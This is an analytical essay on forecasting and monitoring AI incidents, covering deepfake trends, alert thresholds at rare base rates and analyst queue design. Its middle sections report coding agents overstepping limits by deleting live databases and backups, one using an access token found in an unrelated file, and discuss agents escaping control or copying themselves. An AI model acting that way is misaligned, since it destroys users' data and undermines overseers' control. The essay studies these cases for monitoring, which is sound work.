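Deepfake fraud is a good candidate for warnings about a whole class of incident, because news coverage is unlikely to reveal the next victim. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to establish when deepfakes became a lasting problem, using 296 incidents of all kinds, including fraud, from March 2017 to September 2025. The researchers used the popularity of deepfake software, Google searches for "deepfake" and the trend over time to estimate how many incidents to expect each month. They then ran an algorithm that looks for lasting changes in the gap between the expected and actual numbers.

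The algorithm found a lasting rise from March 2022, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023. According to the paper, the start of the rise coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. If so, a forecaster could have taken their release as a sign that more deepfake incidents were coming.

But both tools appeared too late to explain the break in March 2022. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Roop's GitHub page dates from 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break, and FaceFusion's dates from 17 August 2023, 17 months after it.

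The date of the break is also uncertain. The researchers measured popularity by GitHub stars and gave older stars less weight. When they varied how fast that weight declined, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. The September date came from the same rate as the main analysis, so the paper gives two dates for what seems to be the same setting. When the data is divided more finely, the largest jump, which the paper calls "the 2023 Shock", comes in January 2023, still before either tool appeared on GitHub.

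The break also could not have been found at the time. The algorithm had data up to September 2025, including the incidents from 2023 onward that made the change obvious. From October 2021 to December 2022, the database had only about 0.7 deepfake incidents a month. An analyst in the spring of 2022 would have seen roughly two in a quarter, far too few to identify a lasting change.

A tool's release may still be a reasonable sign that misuse will increase. Someone who saw Roop spreading in the summer of 2023 could have warned of more deepfake incidents, and the monthly average rose from 6.7 in 2023 and 2024 to 13.2 between February and September 2025. But incidents had started to increase before Roop came out, so the warning could have proved correct even if Roop didn't cause the rise. Testing whether releases predict misuse would require including every comparable tool, especially those whose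 release wasn't followed by a rise in incidents.

The amount of misuse is harder still to predict. The paper uses three statistical models to forecast deepfake incidents over the 12 months after September 2025, and the results are 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. All three forecasts imply that the problem will continue, but the range is too wide to be much help to a bank deciding how many fraud investigators to hire.

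Someone also has to be able to act on the warning. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash involving one of its test cars in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have already copied. The paper suggests that platforms can do more, because the number of deepfakes fell relative to expectations after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. However, the comparison covers three months on either side of the change, when the database had about 0.3 incidents a month, so one or two incidents could have produced the whole effect.

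### Open-source intelligence and loss of control

Open-source intelligence is the collection and analysis of publicly available information, such as social media posts and company filings. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The proposal draws on earlier research and interviews with 14 experts in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and human rights investigations.

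They consider two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes from the system it runs on and acquires resources by itself, which would require abilities that they think current systems haven't fully demonstrated. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. They prioritize the second scenario because it requires no new abilities. Their example is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

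Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of observable trace and rate each one on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Only two rate high on both: transcripts of AI misbehaviour that users share, and outputs that go far beyond what a task requires or show skill out of proportion to it. Reports in AI incident databases are easy to monitor but rate only medium on how much they would reveal.

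Bollinger and colleagues are too optimistic about access in places. They say in their summary that analysts could use the three priority methods without help from AI developers. One is to look for AI systems that make unexpected outside connections or copy themselves, but in their list of traces they rate its feasibility as low unless a regulator provides access. They also acknowledge that many of the most revealing traces are in private records, such as companies' internal logs.

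Most of these traces would help detect incidents rather than forecast them. A transcript of an agent ignoring an instruction records something that has already happened. It is an early sign of something worse only if minor misbehaviour tends to precede serious incidents, which the study of transcripts shared on X could not establish. Procurement records and budgets are more promising, because they can show that an institution is handing more work to AI before anything has gone wrong. But most institutions that buy AI agents will never have a serious incident, so these records would measure exposure better than danger.

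Bollinger and colleagues also argue that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, so monitors should watch how people respond to agents as well as what the agents do. Lemkin's posts fit this idea. On 17 July, he reported spending $607.70 on top of his subscription in three and a half days and said he wasn't even mad. But many satisfied customers write similar posts, and most of them don't lose a database.

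The proposal acknowledges that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has tested its methods on real cases because, according to Bollinger and colleagues, there were no confirmed ones as of June 2026. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed the following month would make a useful test. The earliest went back to April, so researchers could check whether any public trace existed before the disclosure.

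### Warning about a class or about the next incident

Public signs can show that a kind of incident is becoming more likely, and coding agents that delete live data are the best example so far. The AWS outage came five months after the Replit case. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes two more cases. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club used an out-of-date file and deleted the live database and its automatic backups. The PocketOS deletion in April was similar, except that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. A warning in July 2025 that coding agents would destroy more live systems would have been correct three times in nine months.

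The warning could also have described the dangerous conditions. In the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived only because of a copy or recovery function the agent could not reach. Without knowing anything about the next incident, a company could check whether its agents can delete both its live data and its backups.

The same cases give little support to the claim that outsiders can use public signs to predict when and where the next incident will happen. A model trained on the Replit deletion might well have ranked Replit as the most likely place for another incident, but the next three cases happened elsewhere. The out-of-date file and the stray access token were internal details at two organisations, so no newspaper could have reported them in advance.

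Single incidents are easier to forecast when the same harm recurs in one place. If a robotaxi fleet has blocked ambulances in the same city several times, a forecaster can predict the company, the city and perhaps the month of the next incident. Even then, news coverage helps only if it makes the forecast more accurate than assuming the recent rate will continue.

Warnings about a class of incidents have the opposite problem, because a vague one is almost certain to come true. A useful warning must include the number of incidents expected and a deadline. Based on the cases described here, a forecast in July 2025 of at least two more destructive failures by coding agents within six months would have been wrong, since only the AWS outage happened in that period. The same forecast with a one-year deadline would have been right. To show that the risk was increasing, the forecaster would also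 need the rate of such failures before July 2025.

Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, financial firms count incidents with the same root cause together when deciding whether they are serious enough to report. A monitor of AI incidents could do the same for cases where agents delete data without permission, counting small losses described on user forums together with the cases that reach the news.

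## Setting the alert threshold when incidents are rare

A model that detects or forecasts incidents gives each case a score, and the people who run it choose how high a score must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more incidents but raises more false alerts. When incidents are rare, false alerts can outnumber correct ones many times over, even if the model did very well in tests.

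### How precision falls with the base rate

Precision depends on the base rate *p*, the recall *R* and the false positive rate *F*. Incidents that trigger an alert make up a share *pR* of all cases, and harmless cases that trigger one make up a share (1 − *p*)*F*. This gives the formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026):

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

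A model with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has a precision of 90% if half of all cases are incidents. If only 1% are incidents, its precision drops to about 8%, because there are 99 harmless cases for every incident.

The OECD's monitor has a base rate of roughly 1%, if it keeps about 10 of 1,000 events a day. The table shows an analyst's daily workload at that rate, assuming a recall of 0.9 and 15 minutes per alert.

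| False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Total | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 99 | 108 | 27 hours |
| 0.01 | 9 | 10 | 19 | Under 5 hours |

Reviewing the alerts would take more than three people working full time at the higher false positive rate, but a single analyst could do it in an afternoon at the lower one. At the lower rate, about half the alerts would be correct, as is generally the case when the false positive rate is close to the base rate.

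Axelsson (1999) concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit software that detects intruders in computer systems, and that such software would need a "perhaps unattainably low" false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when it searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs, which included three incidents. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs.

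The same formula applies to forecasts. Suppose a system monitors 20 AI developers for 52 weeks and ten serious incidents occur, each in a different company-week. That gives 1,040 company-weeks, 1,030 of them without a serious incident. With a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the system raises 7 correct alerts and 103 false ones, so its precision is about 6%.

This is only about two alerts a week, but each one takes longer to check than a news article. An analyst can usually tell whether an article describes an incident by reading it. To check a forecast that a company will have an incident next week, the analyst might have to contact the company, look through user complaints and ask what has changed in the product.

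Real forecasts of rare events have similar precision. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that used news topics and existing armed conflict to predict civil wars a year ahead. It caught almost 90% of outbreaks with a false positive rate of 20%. Civil wars break out in roughly 2% of cases, so the formula gives a precision of about 8%.

The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, forecasts new mass killings, which begin in about 1% of countries each year. According to its 2020 analysis, *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*, a threshold of 4% risk would have caught 71% of the mass killings that had begun since 1994. It would also have produced about twenty false alarms for each one. No threshold gave more correct alarms than false ones.

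### Why F1 scores from balanced tests mislead

Ning and colleagues' nested model had an F1 score of 0.90 in Mexico, in a test that compared the days before protests with five-day periods without protests. About half the test cases appear to have been positive. A model with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 would get the same score on such a test, but its F1 would fall to 0.15 if only 1% of cases were positive.

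*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains that the base rate affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate. A test on a balanced sample can therefore still be useful if it reports the last two. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a formula for correcting precision when researchers have kept every rare case but only a sample of the common ones:

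adjusted precision = *a* × TP / (*a* × TP + *b* × FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alerts in the test. The weight *a* is the real base rate divided by the test's base rate, and *b* is the same ratio for harmless cases. Suppose a test with 100 incidents and 100 harmless cases gives 90 correct alerts and 10 false ones. If the real base rate is 1%, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 1.98, so precision falls from 90% to 8%.

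This correction works only if the harmless cases in the test resemble those that occur in real use. The nested model's quiet periods were probably too easy to recognise, so its false positive rate would be higher in practice. The base rate mattered less for protests, at least in Mexico's larger cities, where they were common. AI incidents are rarer, so a balanced test would be much further from real conditions.

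The test also needs enough harmless cases to estimate the false positive rate precisely. If a model raises no false alerts in 100 harmless cases, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If it were that high, four out of five alerts would be false at a base rate of 1% and a recall of 0.9. Harmless cases are plentiful, so testers can usually include many more than 100.

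### What a dozen incidents can show

More incidents are much harder to get. Mexico had over 2,000 protests in two years. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that mishandled talk of suicide or self-harm, and found only eight individual cases for 2024 and 2025. A model like the nested one, with 300 weights to learn, would have more than 35 weights per case.

Having few incidents also makes a test hard to interpret. Suppose a system warns before 9 of 12 incidents, for a measured recall of 75%. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for its true recall, calculated in three ways, and for the true recall of a system that warns before all 12.

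| Method | 9 of 12 caught | 12 of 12 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 51% to 99% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 47% to 91% | 76% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 43% to 95% | 74% to 100% |

The normal approximation gives the perfect score an interval of zero width, which is wrong because twelve successes can't prove that a system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it on small tests of language models, partly for this reason. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the most cautious of the three. In simulations and on real test data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval gave the best balance between being narrow and containing the true value.

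Even with the Wilson interval, the system could be missing anywhere from one incident in ten to more than half of them. Narrowing the range to about ten percentage points either way would take around 70 incidents, or six years at twelve a year. By then, the AI systems and the ways they fail would have changed.

The Early Warning Project had only three new mass killings to test its forecasts against between 2015 and 2020, so it applied its 2020 model to earlier years, back to 1994, which gave it 33 mass killings. The project's annual list of the 30 countries most at risk would have included 21 of them (64%), but the Wilson interval is still wide, from 47% to 78%.

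### Remedies and their costs

Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents nascent but note that incident forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields. Forecasters of other rare events have found several ways to get more from little data, though each has drawbacks.

The simplest way to get more examples is to pool different types of event. The Early Warning Project forecast only mass killings by states until 2017, when it added those by non-state groups, according to its *Methodology*. Pooling different types of AI incident would multiply the examples, but a model trained on them can learn only what the types have in common, which may be little more than press attention.

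A forecaster can also widen a category one step at a time. Mengesha and colleagues count partial matches, which are incidents that meet some but not all of the conditions in a question. A question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would have few full matches but many partial ones, such as similar deaths among adults. If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question is probably too narrow. Including the adult deaths adds cases with the same mechanism of harm, though the warning signs may differ by age.

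The Early Warning Project also lengthened its forecasts from one year to two, partly because events are less rare over a longer period. In the example with 20 developers, using quarters instead of weeks would leave 80 company-quarters. If each of the ten incidents fell in a different one, the same recall and false positive rate would give 7 correct alerts and 7 false ones, raising precision from 6% to 50%. But each alert would then cover three months, and there would still be only ten incidents to train the model on.

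### Near misses as outcomes

Near misses are usually more common than serious accidents, so a model that predicts them has more examples to learn from. In the 1930s, Heinrich used insurance data to estimate that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* notes that this pyramid has critics and describes a later version with 30 near misses for every major injury. Sixty near misses would imply 0.2 major injuries under Heinrich's ratio and two under the later one. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a ratio from another field holds for AI.

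Road safety researchers have a better method for some kinds of crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. The method takes the closest encounters, fits a curve to how often each degree of closeness occurs, and extends the curve to zero seconds, which is a crash. This gives an expected number of crashes without crash records.

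The method works because near misses and crashes are measured on the same scale. AI incidents have no such scale yet. For agents that delete data, one candidate is the number of safeguards (such as permission checks, backups and recovery functions) left between the agent and permanent loss. Even with a scale, uneven reporting would distort records of near misses, as it does records of incidents.

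### Two-stage screening

Adding a second model can shorten the analyst's queue without requiring new incidents as training data. Suppose two models each have a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and the second checks only what the first flags. If their errors are independent, the pair has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01. That would cut the daily queue in the OECD example from 108 alerts to 19.

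Recall falls with each stage, and nobody sees the incidents that the first model discards. The gain also shrinks if the models make the same mistakes. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues averaged the scores of two language models, no pair did better than Claude Opus 4.6 alone. This is a reason to doubt that the models' mistakes are independent, although averaging scores isn't the same as screening in sequence, and the other models were weaker. Running the same model twice would help even less, because Opus gave nearly identical scores each time.

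### A fixed number of cases

An analyst can also skip the threshold and read the same number of top-ranked cases every day. Similarly, the Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* ranks more than 160 countries for 2025–26 and treats the top 30 as high risk. In a historical test, the project's list included nearly two in three new mass killings, compared with about one in five for a random list of 30.

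Reviewing a fixed number of the highest-scoring items each day makes the workload predictable, and the scores only need to rank the items correctly. But the number of incidents varies. An analyst who reads 20 items a day will review at least 18 false alarms on a day with two incidents and miss at least ten incidents on a day with 30.

*The Currents of Conflict*, which predicts armed conflict in small areas, compromises by setting the threshold at 0.06 because this produces about as many predicted conflicts as occurred in the last month of the training data. The rule assumes that next month will be much like this one. In the test, the model missed conflicts as fighting spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and raised false alarms in north-eastern Nigeria, where conflict had declined.

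### Expert judgement

When there is too little data to train a model, experts can estimate some of the numbers. Suppose an expert believes that a developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year, and the forecaster gives that opinion as much weight as 20 company-years of data. The opinion then counts as two incidents in 20 company-years. If the forecaster observes one incident in another five company-years, the combined estimate is 3 in 25, or 12%. The observed data alone would give 20%.

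The estimate is steadier, but it depends mostly on the expert's judgement, and if that is wrong, correcting it will take years of data. A forecaster can check how much the results depend on such judgements. *CERES* (2026), an early warning system for food crises, uses weights that its developers chose. Changing the weights by 20% up or down moved 4 of 43 regions to a different alert level. This result is reassuring only if the weights are within 20% of the right values, and nobody knows how far off a first guess would be for AI incidents.

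The experts sometimes know too little to help, so Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate if the experts can't agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

### Comparing a missed incident with a wasted review

Whichever of these remedies is used, the right threshold still depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed incident. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, worked out this tradeoff for a system that predicts armed conflict from more than four million newspaper articles. They were most interested in countries that had been peaceful for at least ten years, where conflict breaks out in only about 0.2% of months. In those countries, past conflict was almost useless for ranking the risks, with an AUC of 0.53, while news text had an AUC of 0.79. This is encouraging for news-based forecasts of rare events,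 but at that base rate, even a model with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 would be right in only about one of every 56 alerts.

Acting on an alert is worthwhile if the expected damage it prevents is greater than its cost. The break-even probability is therefore:

threshold = cost of acting / (chance that acting works × damage avoided)

Mueller and Rauh assumed that an intervention costs $1 billion, that a conflict does $100 billion of damage, and that one intervention in four succeeds. The formula then gives a threshold of 4%. When they calculated total costs using their model's forecasts for 2005 to 2020, the cheapest threshold was 4.7%. Under these assumptions, a conflict was coming in only about 16% of the cases that called for action, but acting still saved money overall. If only one intervention in 20 works, the threshold rises to about 20%.

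The same method works for the 20 developers. Suppose that following up an alert costs $2,000, that a serious incident does $200,000 of damage, and that follow-up prevents one incident in four. Each correct alert is then worth $50,000 on average, so the break-even probability is again 4%. The table compares three thresholds using invented numbers.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Net benefit |
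|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 0.02 | 4 | 21 | $150,000 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 103 | $130,000 |
| Low | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9 | 309 | −$186,000 |

The high threshold is best, although it misses six of the ten incidents. Lowering it to medium adds 85 alerts, of which only 3 are correct. The precision of these extra alerts is 3.5%, which is below the break-even point, even though the medium threshold's overall precision of 6% is above it.

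If follow-ups worked half the time, the break-even probability would be 2% and the medium threshold would be best, with a net benefit of $480,000. More serious incidents would justify a lower threshold. If an incident caused $2 million of damage and follow-ups worked one time in four, as originally assumed, the break-even probability would be 0.4%, and even the low threshold would be worth its 318 follow-ups. Separate thresholds for minor and severe incidents therefore make sense if the model can distinguish between them.

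With so few incidents, luck can also change which threshold comes out best. If the medium threshold had caught eight incidents instead of seven, its net benefit would have been $178,000, the highest of the three. A forecaster who has seen only ten incidents should therefore treat the result as provisional and lean towards the threshold whose mistakes are easier to tolerate.

A break-even probability is useful only if the model's scores are real probabilities. A model trained on equal numbers of incidents and harmless cases gives scores that are far too high for use where incidents are rare. If its scores are accurate for that balanced sample and the real base rate is 1%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 1%, and a score of 0.8 to about 4%. An operator who wants to act at 4% should therefore set the threshold at about 0.8, not 0.04.

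The calculation is also too harsh in treating every follow-up on a false alert as a complete waste. Mueller and Rauh's model showed a high risk for Lesotho in 2014. This counted as a false alarm because the conflict data recorded no deaths, but there was gunfire that August in what people called a coup attempt. Similarly, an analyst who follows up an alert about a coding agent may find that the agent can delete a customer's backups. Fixing that would be worth something even if no incident was about to happen.

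## Running the analyst's queue and testing it

Once a project has chosen a threshold, an analyst has to review the alerts. A queue for AI incidents would have eight steps: collect reports, merge duplicates, score what remains, show the evidence and a rival explanation beside each score, review in ranked order, record the decision, escalate serious cases, and feed the decisions back into the model. The best evidence on how these queues work comes from EMBERS and from public health teams, who have searched the news for outbreaks since the 1990s.

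### How analysts used EMBERS

The analysts who did "analytic triage" wanted EMBERS to catch as many protests as possible. Those who used its alerts as research data, for example to study whether oil market disruptions led to unrest, wanted only alerts that were likely to be right.

Muthiah and colleagues served both groups by letting analysts set their own cut-off for the expected-quality score, which EMBERS used to suppress weak alerts. The score predicted an alert's accuracy, not the importance of the event. A routine weekly march could easily score higher than a national uprising, because recent history is a good guide to its place, cause and type of protester. A queue for AI incidents would need a separate estimate of severity.

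Later EMBERS alerts came with written narratives that combined descriptions of the people involved from Wikipedia, the system's own statistics, and reasons for the protest that software had inferred from the text. The narrative for Caracas in February 2014 listed five similar warnings in the past two days, five in the past seven and five in the past thirty. All five therefore came in the last two days, so either something had just changed or EMBERS was repeatedly picking up the same story.

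The analyst could find out which by opening the audit trail. The narrative mentioned an article from 17 February, the day before the predicted protest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a web page where an analyst could choose an alert, see which model had issued it and read the source texts with the relevant passages highlighted. Another tool let analysts remove a data source and see which alerts changed. The EMBERS team did not report whether any of this helped analysts make better decisions.

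### Collecting reports

The most common failure in collection is probably a source that stops working without anyone noticing. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, looks for outbreaks abroad with EIOS, a system hosted by the World Health Organization (WHO) that gathers news and other public reports. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, checked the 56 sources on the team's daily list and found only 35 active. EIOS had marked five of the others as inactive but still showed the remaining 16 as working, although they had delivered nothing for months. The team had no weekly count of articles from each source, which would have revealed the problem.

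Finding more outbreaks or other health threats ("signals") by adding sources takes a lot of work. For two weeks in July 2023, the officer on duty screened the usual list of sources while an evaluator screened a much larger one. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

| | Usual list | Large list |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals covered, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
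| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The large list covered one more signal than the small one but contained 34,408 more articles, and it typically had the news half a day sooner. Four signals were on neither list because they came through restricted official channels, such as the EU's warning system for health authorities. A signal counted as covered if any article on the list mentioned it, whether or not the officer noticed, so these results don't measure how well officers spotted signals. The 20 signals included only those the team reported, so a threat that everyone at the institute missed would not lower either score.

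A queue also needs a way for people to send in reports. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Chen and colleagues note that nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. A monitor that checks for errors and delays will also miss nonsensical output if the model returns it on time.

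Most of these incidents were slow responses, outages and failed deployments, so 38.3% isn't an estimate of the share of harmful AI incidents a news monitor would miss. In a closer study of severe cases, 14.5% involved bad output, the type most like an AI incident as the OECD defines it. The 38.3% figure also leaves out any incident that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.

People's reports were false alarms less often than the monitors' alerts (6.6% against 11.0%), but they were harder to route. Engineers passed 14.3% of the reports on to another team, compared with about 9% of the alerts, which usually identify the service at fault. A submission form for AI incidents could reduce this problem by including fields for the product, version and date.

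### Merging duplicates

Software that merges reports can merge too little or too much, and merging too much is much harder to notice. The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe, a public system that collects news about fake and substandard medicines, treats two articles as duplicates if 90% of their headline text is the same. Freifeld, Van Assche and colleagues (2026), in *The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe*, tested this rule on 1,165 articles that analysts had already sorted by hand. The rule caught only 249 of 817 duplicates and wrongly discarded 10 of 348 original reports.

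Analysts spend extra time reading the 568 duplicates that the software missed, though they soon notice the repetition. The ten lost originals go unnoticed because the Globe's analysts don't review articles that the software has discarded as duplicates. A safer design would keep merged articles in a group that an analyst can open, and have someone check a few groups each week.

### Scoring, evidence and rival explanations

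A score can accurately measure something other than what the analyst needs. HealthMap, an outbreak-monitoring website, sorted its articles into breaking news, warnings, follow-ups, background and unrelated items, but displayed only the breaking news, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Keller, Blench and colleagues, 2009). This suited people who wanted to know about new outbreaks, but a forecaster would most want the warnings, which covered early concerns such as the risk of disease after a natural disaster. In a queue for AI incidents, a sign of the same problem would be articles about harm that has already happened appearing at the top.

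Each score should come with the passages behind it and the best ordinary explanation for them. Suppose the queue contains a warning that a coding agent is likely to destroy a customer's data within a month. The passages might be six forum posts about deleted files. The ordinary explanation might be that one popular complaint prompted five other users to describe old losses, or that the company has already fixed the fault. Before contacting anyone, an analyst can check when the files were lost and whether the release notes list a fix.

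A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any score, including a wrong one. To test whether a passage the model cites affected the score, a team can delete the passage and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, the passage wasn't the reason for it. EMBERS had a similar tool that removed whole data sources.

### Reviewing in ranked order

Reviewers get worse at spotting things that rarely appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a visual target. They missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

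Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cases to the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the patients had cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in this workload than six of them did in a laboratory test where cancers were common.

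Reading articles is a different task from searching images, so these percentages may not carry over. Ranking should also help, because it concentrates the relevant items near the top. The medicine monitor's software flagged English articles of which 37% were relevant, so its analysts saw relevant ones often. The danger is greater with forecasts of AI incidents, where perhaps one alert in sixteen would be correct.

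According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets decide faster that nothing is there and raise fewer alarms, both correct and false. A team could therefore track how long each analyst spends per item and what share of items they flag. If both fall while the mix of articles stays the same, the analysts have probably stopped expecting to find anything.

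Remedies for missing rare targets have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one helped, which was adding bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners did not catch more cancers with inserted test cases than with a second person screening. Test cases are still useful for measuring how many incidents an analyst misses.

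Analysts also disagree with one another. When two of the medicine monitor's analysts labelled the same 181 articles as relevant or irrelevant, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66. At the Robert Koch Institute, all six officers met every day to discuss the signals, but Martín-Sánchez and colleagues found that detection still sometimes depended on who was on duty. A team measuring its own progress can therefore mistake the effect of a staff change for a change in risk.

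Seeing a score before reading the article may sway the analyst too. A team can check for this by hiding the scores of a random tenth of the items. If analysts accept 60% of high-scoring items when the score is shown and 40% when it is hidden, the score is influencing some of their decisions.

GPHIN, the Canadian government's outbreak monitor, handled about 4,000 articles a day in 2009. It published the highest-scoring ones automatically, and analysts decided whether to publish, dismiss or issue an alert about the rest. Publishing an irrelevant article on an outbreak monitor does little harm, but an alert that names a company as likely to cause the next AI incident could do a lot. A person should therefore read the highest-scoring items before any alert goes out.

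### Recording and escalating decisions

EIOS helped officers find signals, but it helped much less with documenting and reporting them. The officers' median ratings of how much it helped, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4 for detection, 2 for documentation and 1.5 for reporting. Moving information from EIOS into the daily reports took up a lot of their time.

When recording decisions is a chore, analysts tend to record only the items they accept. If an incident happens months later, nobody can tell whether an analyst dismissed the warning or never saw it. The record for each item should include the score and evidence at the time, the decision, the reason and the date. It should also distinguish "this isn't a warning sign" from "there was too little information to tell". Otherwise the model will treat an analyst's uncertainty as evidence that the article was harmless.

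GPHIN shows how escalation can fail even when analysts do their job. Its alerts went by email to about 450 subscribers in Canada and 520 abroad. In 2018, the Public Health Agency of Canada began requiring senior managers to approve each one. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the agency had issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, but only one in 2019 and one in 2020. The agency issued none for the virus that causes COVID-19, and nobody had told subscribers about the new rule.

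The new rule probably explains most of the drop, but it may not explain the missing COVID-19 alert. GPHIN's analysts never proposed one, and officials said other sources had already shared the news. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) adds that GPHIN picked up the outbreak on 30 December 2019 and that the news had reached senior officials across the government by 1 January. Foreign subscribers got no notice from GPHIN because the daily reports that mentioned the outbreak went only to Canadian officials. The review also found that GPHIN had poor links with the people who assessed risks and that responsibilities weren't always clear.

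A sharp fall in escalations while the number of incoming reports stays the same is therefore a warning. Analysts can also fail in the opposite way, by passing on many signals that lead nowhere. The German team reported 223 signals in six months, and 27 of them reached the national weekly teleconference on infectious diseases. Only two of the six officers agreed that their signals led to public health action, partly because they disagreed about whether informing someone counts as action.

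A queue for AI incidents needs a named recipient for each level of severity before the first alert goes out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest responses to a scheming incident that range from a meeting with the developer to a government's emergency powers. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard classification of incidents, so each team would have to define its own levels and agree on them with the recipients. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also think that an AI emergency might require information within hours or even minutes. The German process was slower, since officers screened articles once each weekday morning and a signal typically took two days to get from the list into a report.

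### Feedback and the random audit

A model that learns only from reviewed articles can't learn from the incidents it wrongly rejected. Suppose a month's articles describe 20 incidents, ten involving robotaxis and ten involving school software. The model gives the robotaxi articles high scores and the school articles low ones, so analysts confirm the first ten incidents and never open the other articles. Recall measured on the reviewed articles is 100%, although the model found only half of the incidents. If the team then retrains the model and treats unopened articles as harmless, the school articles will score even lower. The confirmed incidents will become more alike, and precision may improve at the same time.

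The remedy is to review a random sample of rejected items. If 1% of them were incidents, a sample of 300 would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of containing none. So a team that checks 300 and finds no incidents can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected items are incidents. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* items contains no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is 3/*n*.

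This limit applies to the share of rejected items that are incidents, which can be much smaller than the share of incidents the system misses. Freifeld and colleagues had people check every decision their software made on 15,000 English articles from 2021.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 552 | 955 | 1,507 |
| Rejected | 64 | 13,429 | 13,493 |

The 64 misses were less than 0.5% of the rejected articles but more than 10% of the relevant ones. An audit of 300 rejected articles would have found no misses about one time in four. Even if it found none, an upper limit of 1% on the share of rejected articles that were misses would allow as many as 135 misses, or a fifth of all relevant articles.

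The same audit would be even less informative for the OECD's monitor. If the monitor keeps about ten of 1,000 events a day and 1% of the other 990 are incidents, it misses about as many incidents as it finds. Lowering the upper limit on that share to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 rejected items and finding no incidents. A team could check that many over several months if it didn't change the model in the meantime.

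Sampling more heavily just below the threshold also makes sense, because misses are more likely there. If 1,000 rejected items have scores in that range and the team finds four incidents in a sample of 200, it would estimate about 20 incidents among the 1,000. The team still has to check some of the lowest-scoring items, because incidents of a kind missing from the model's training data could be among them.

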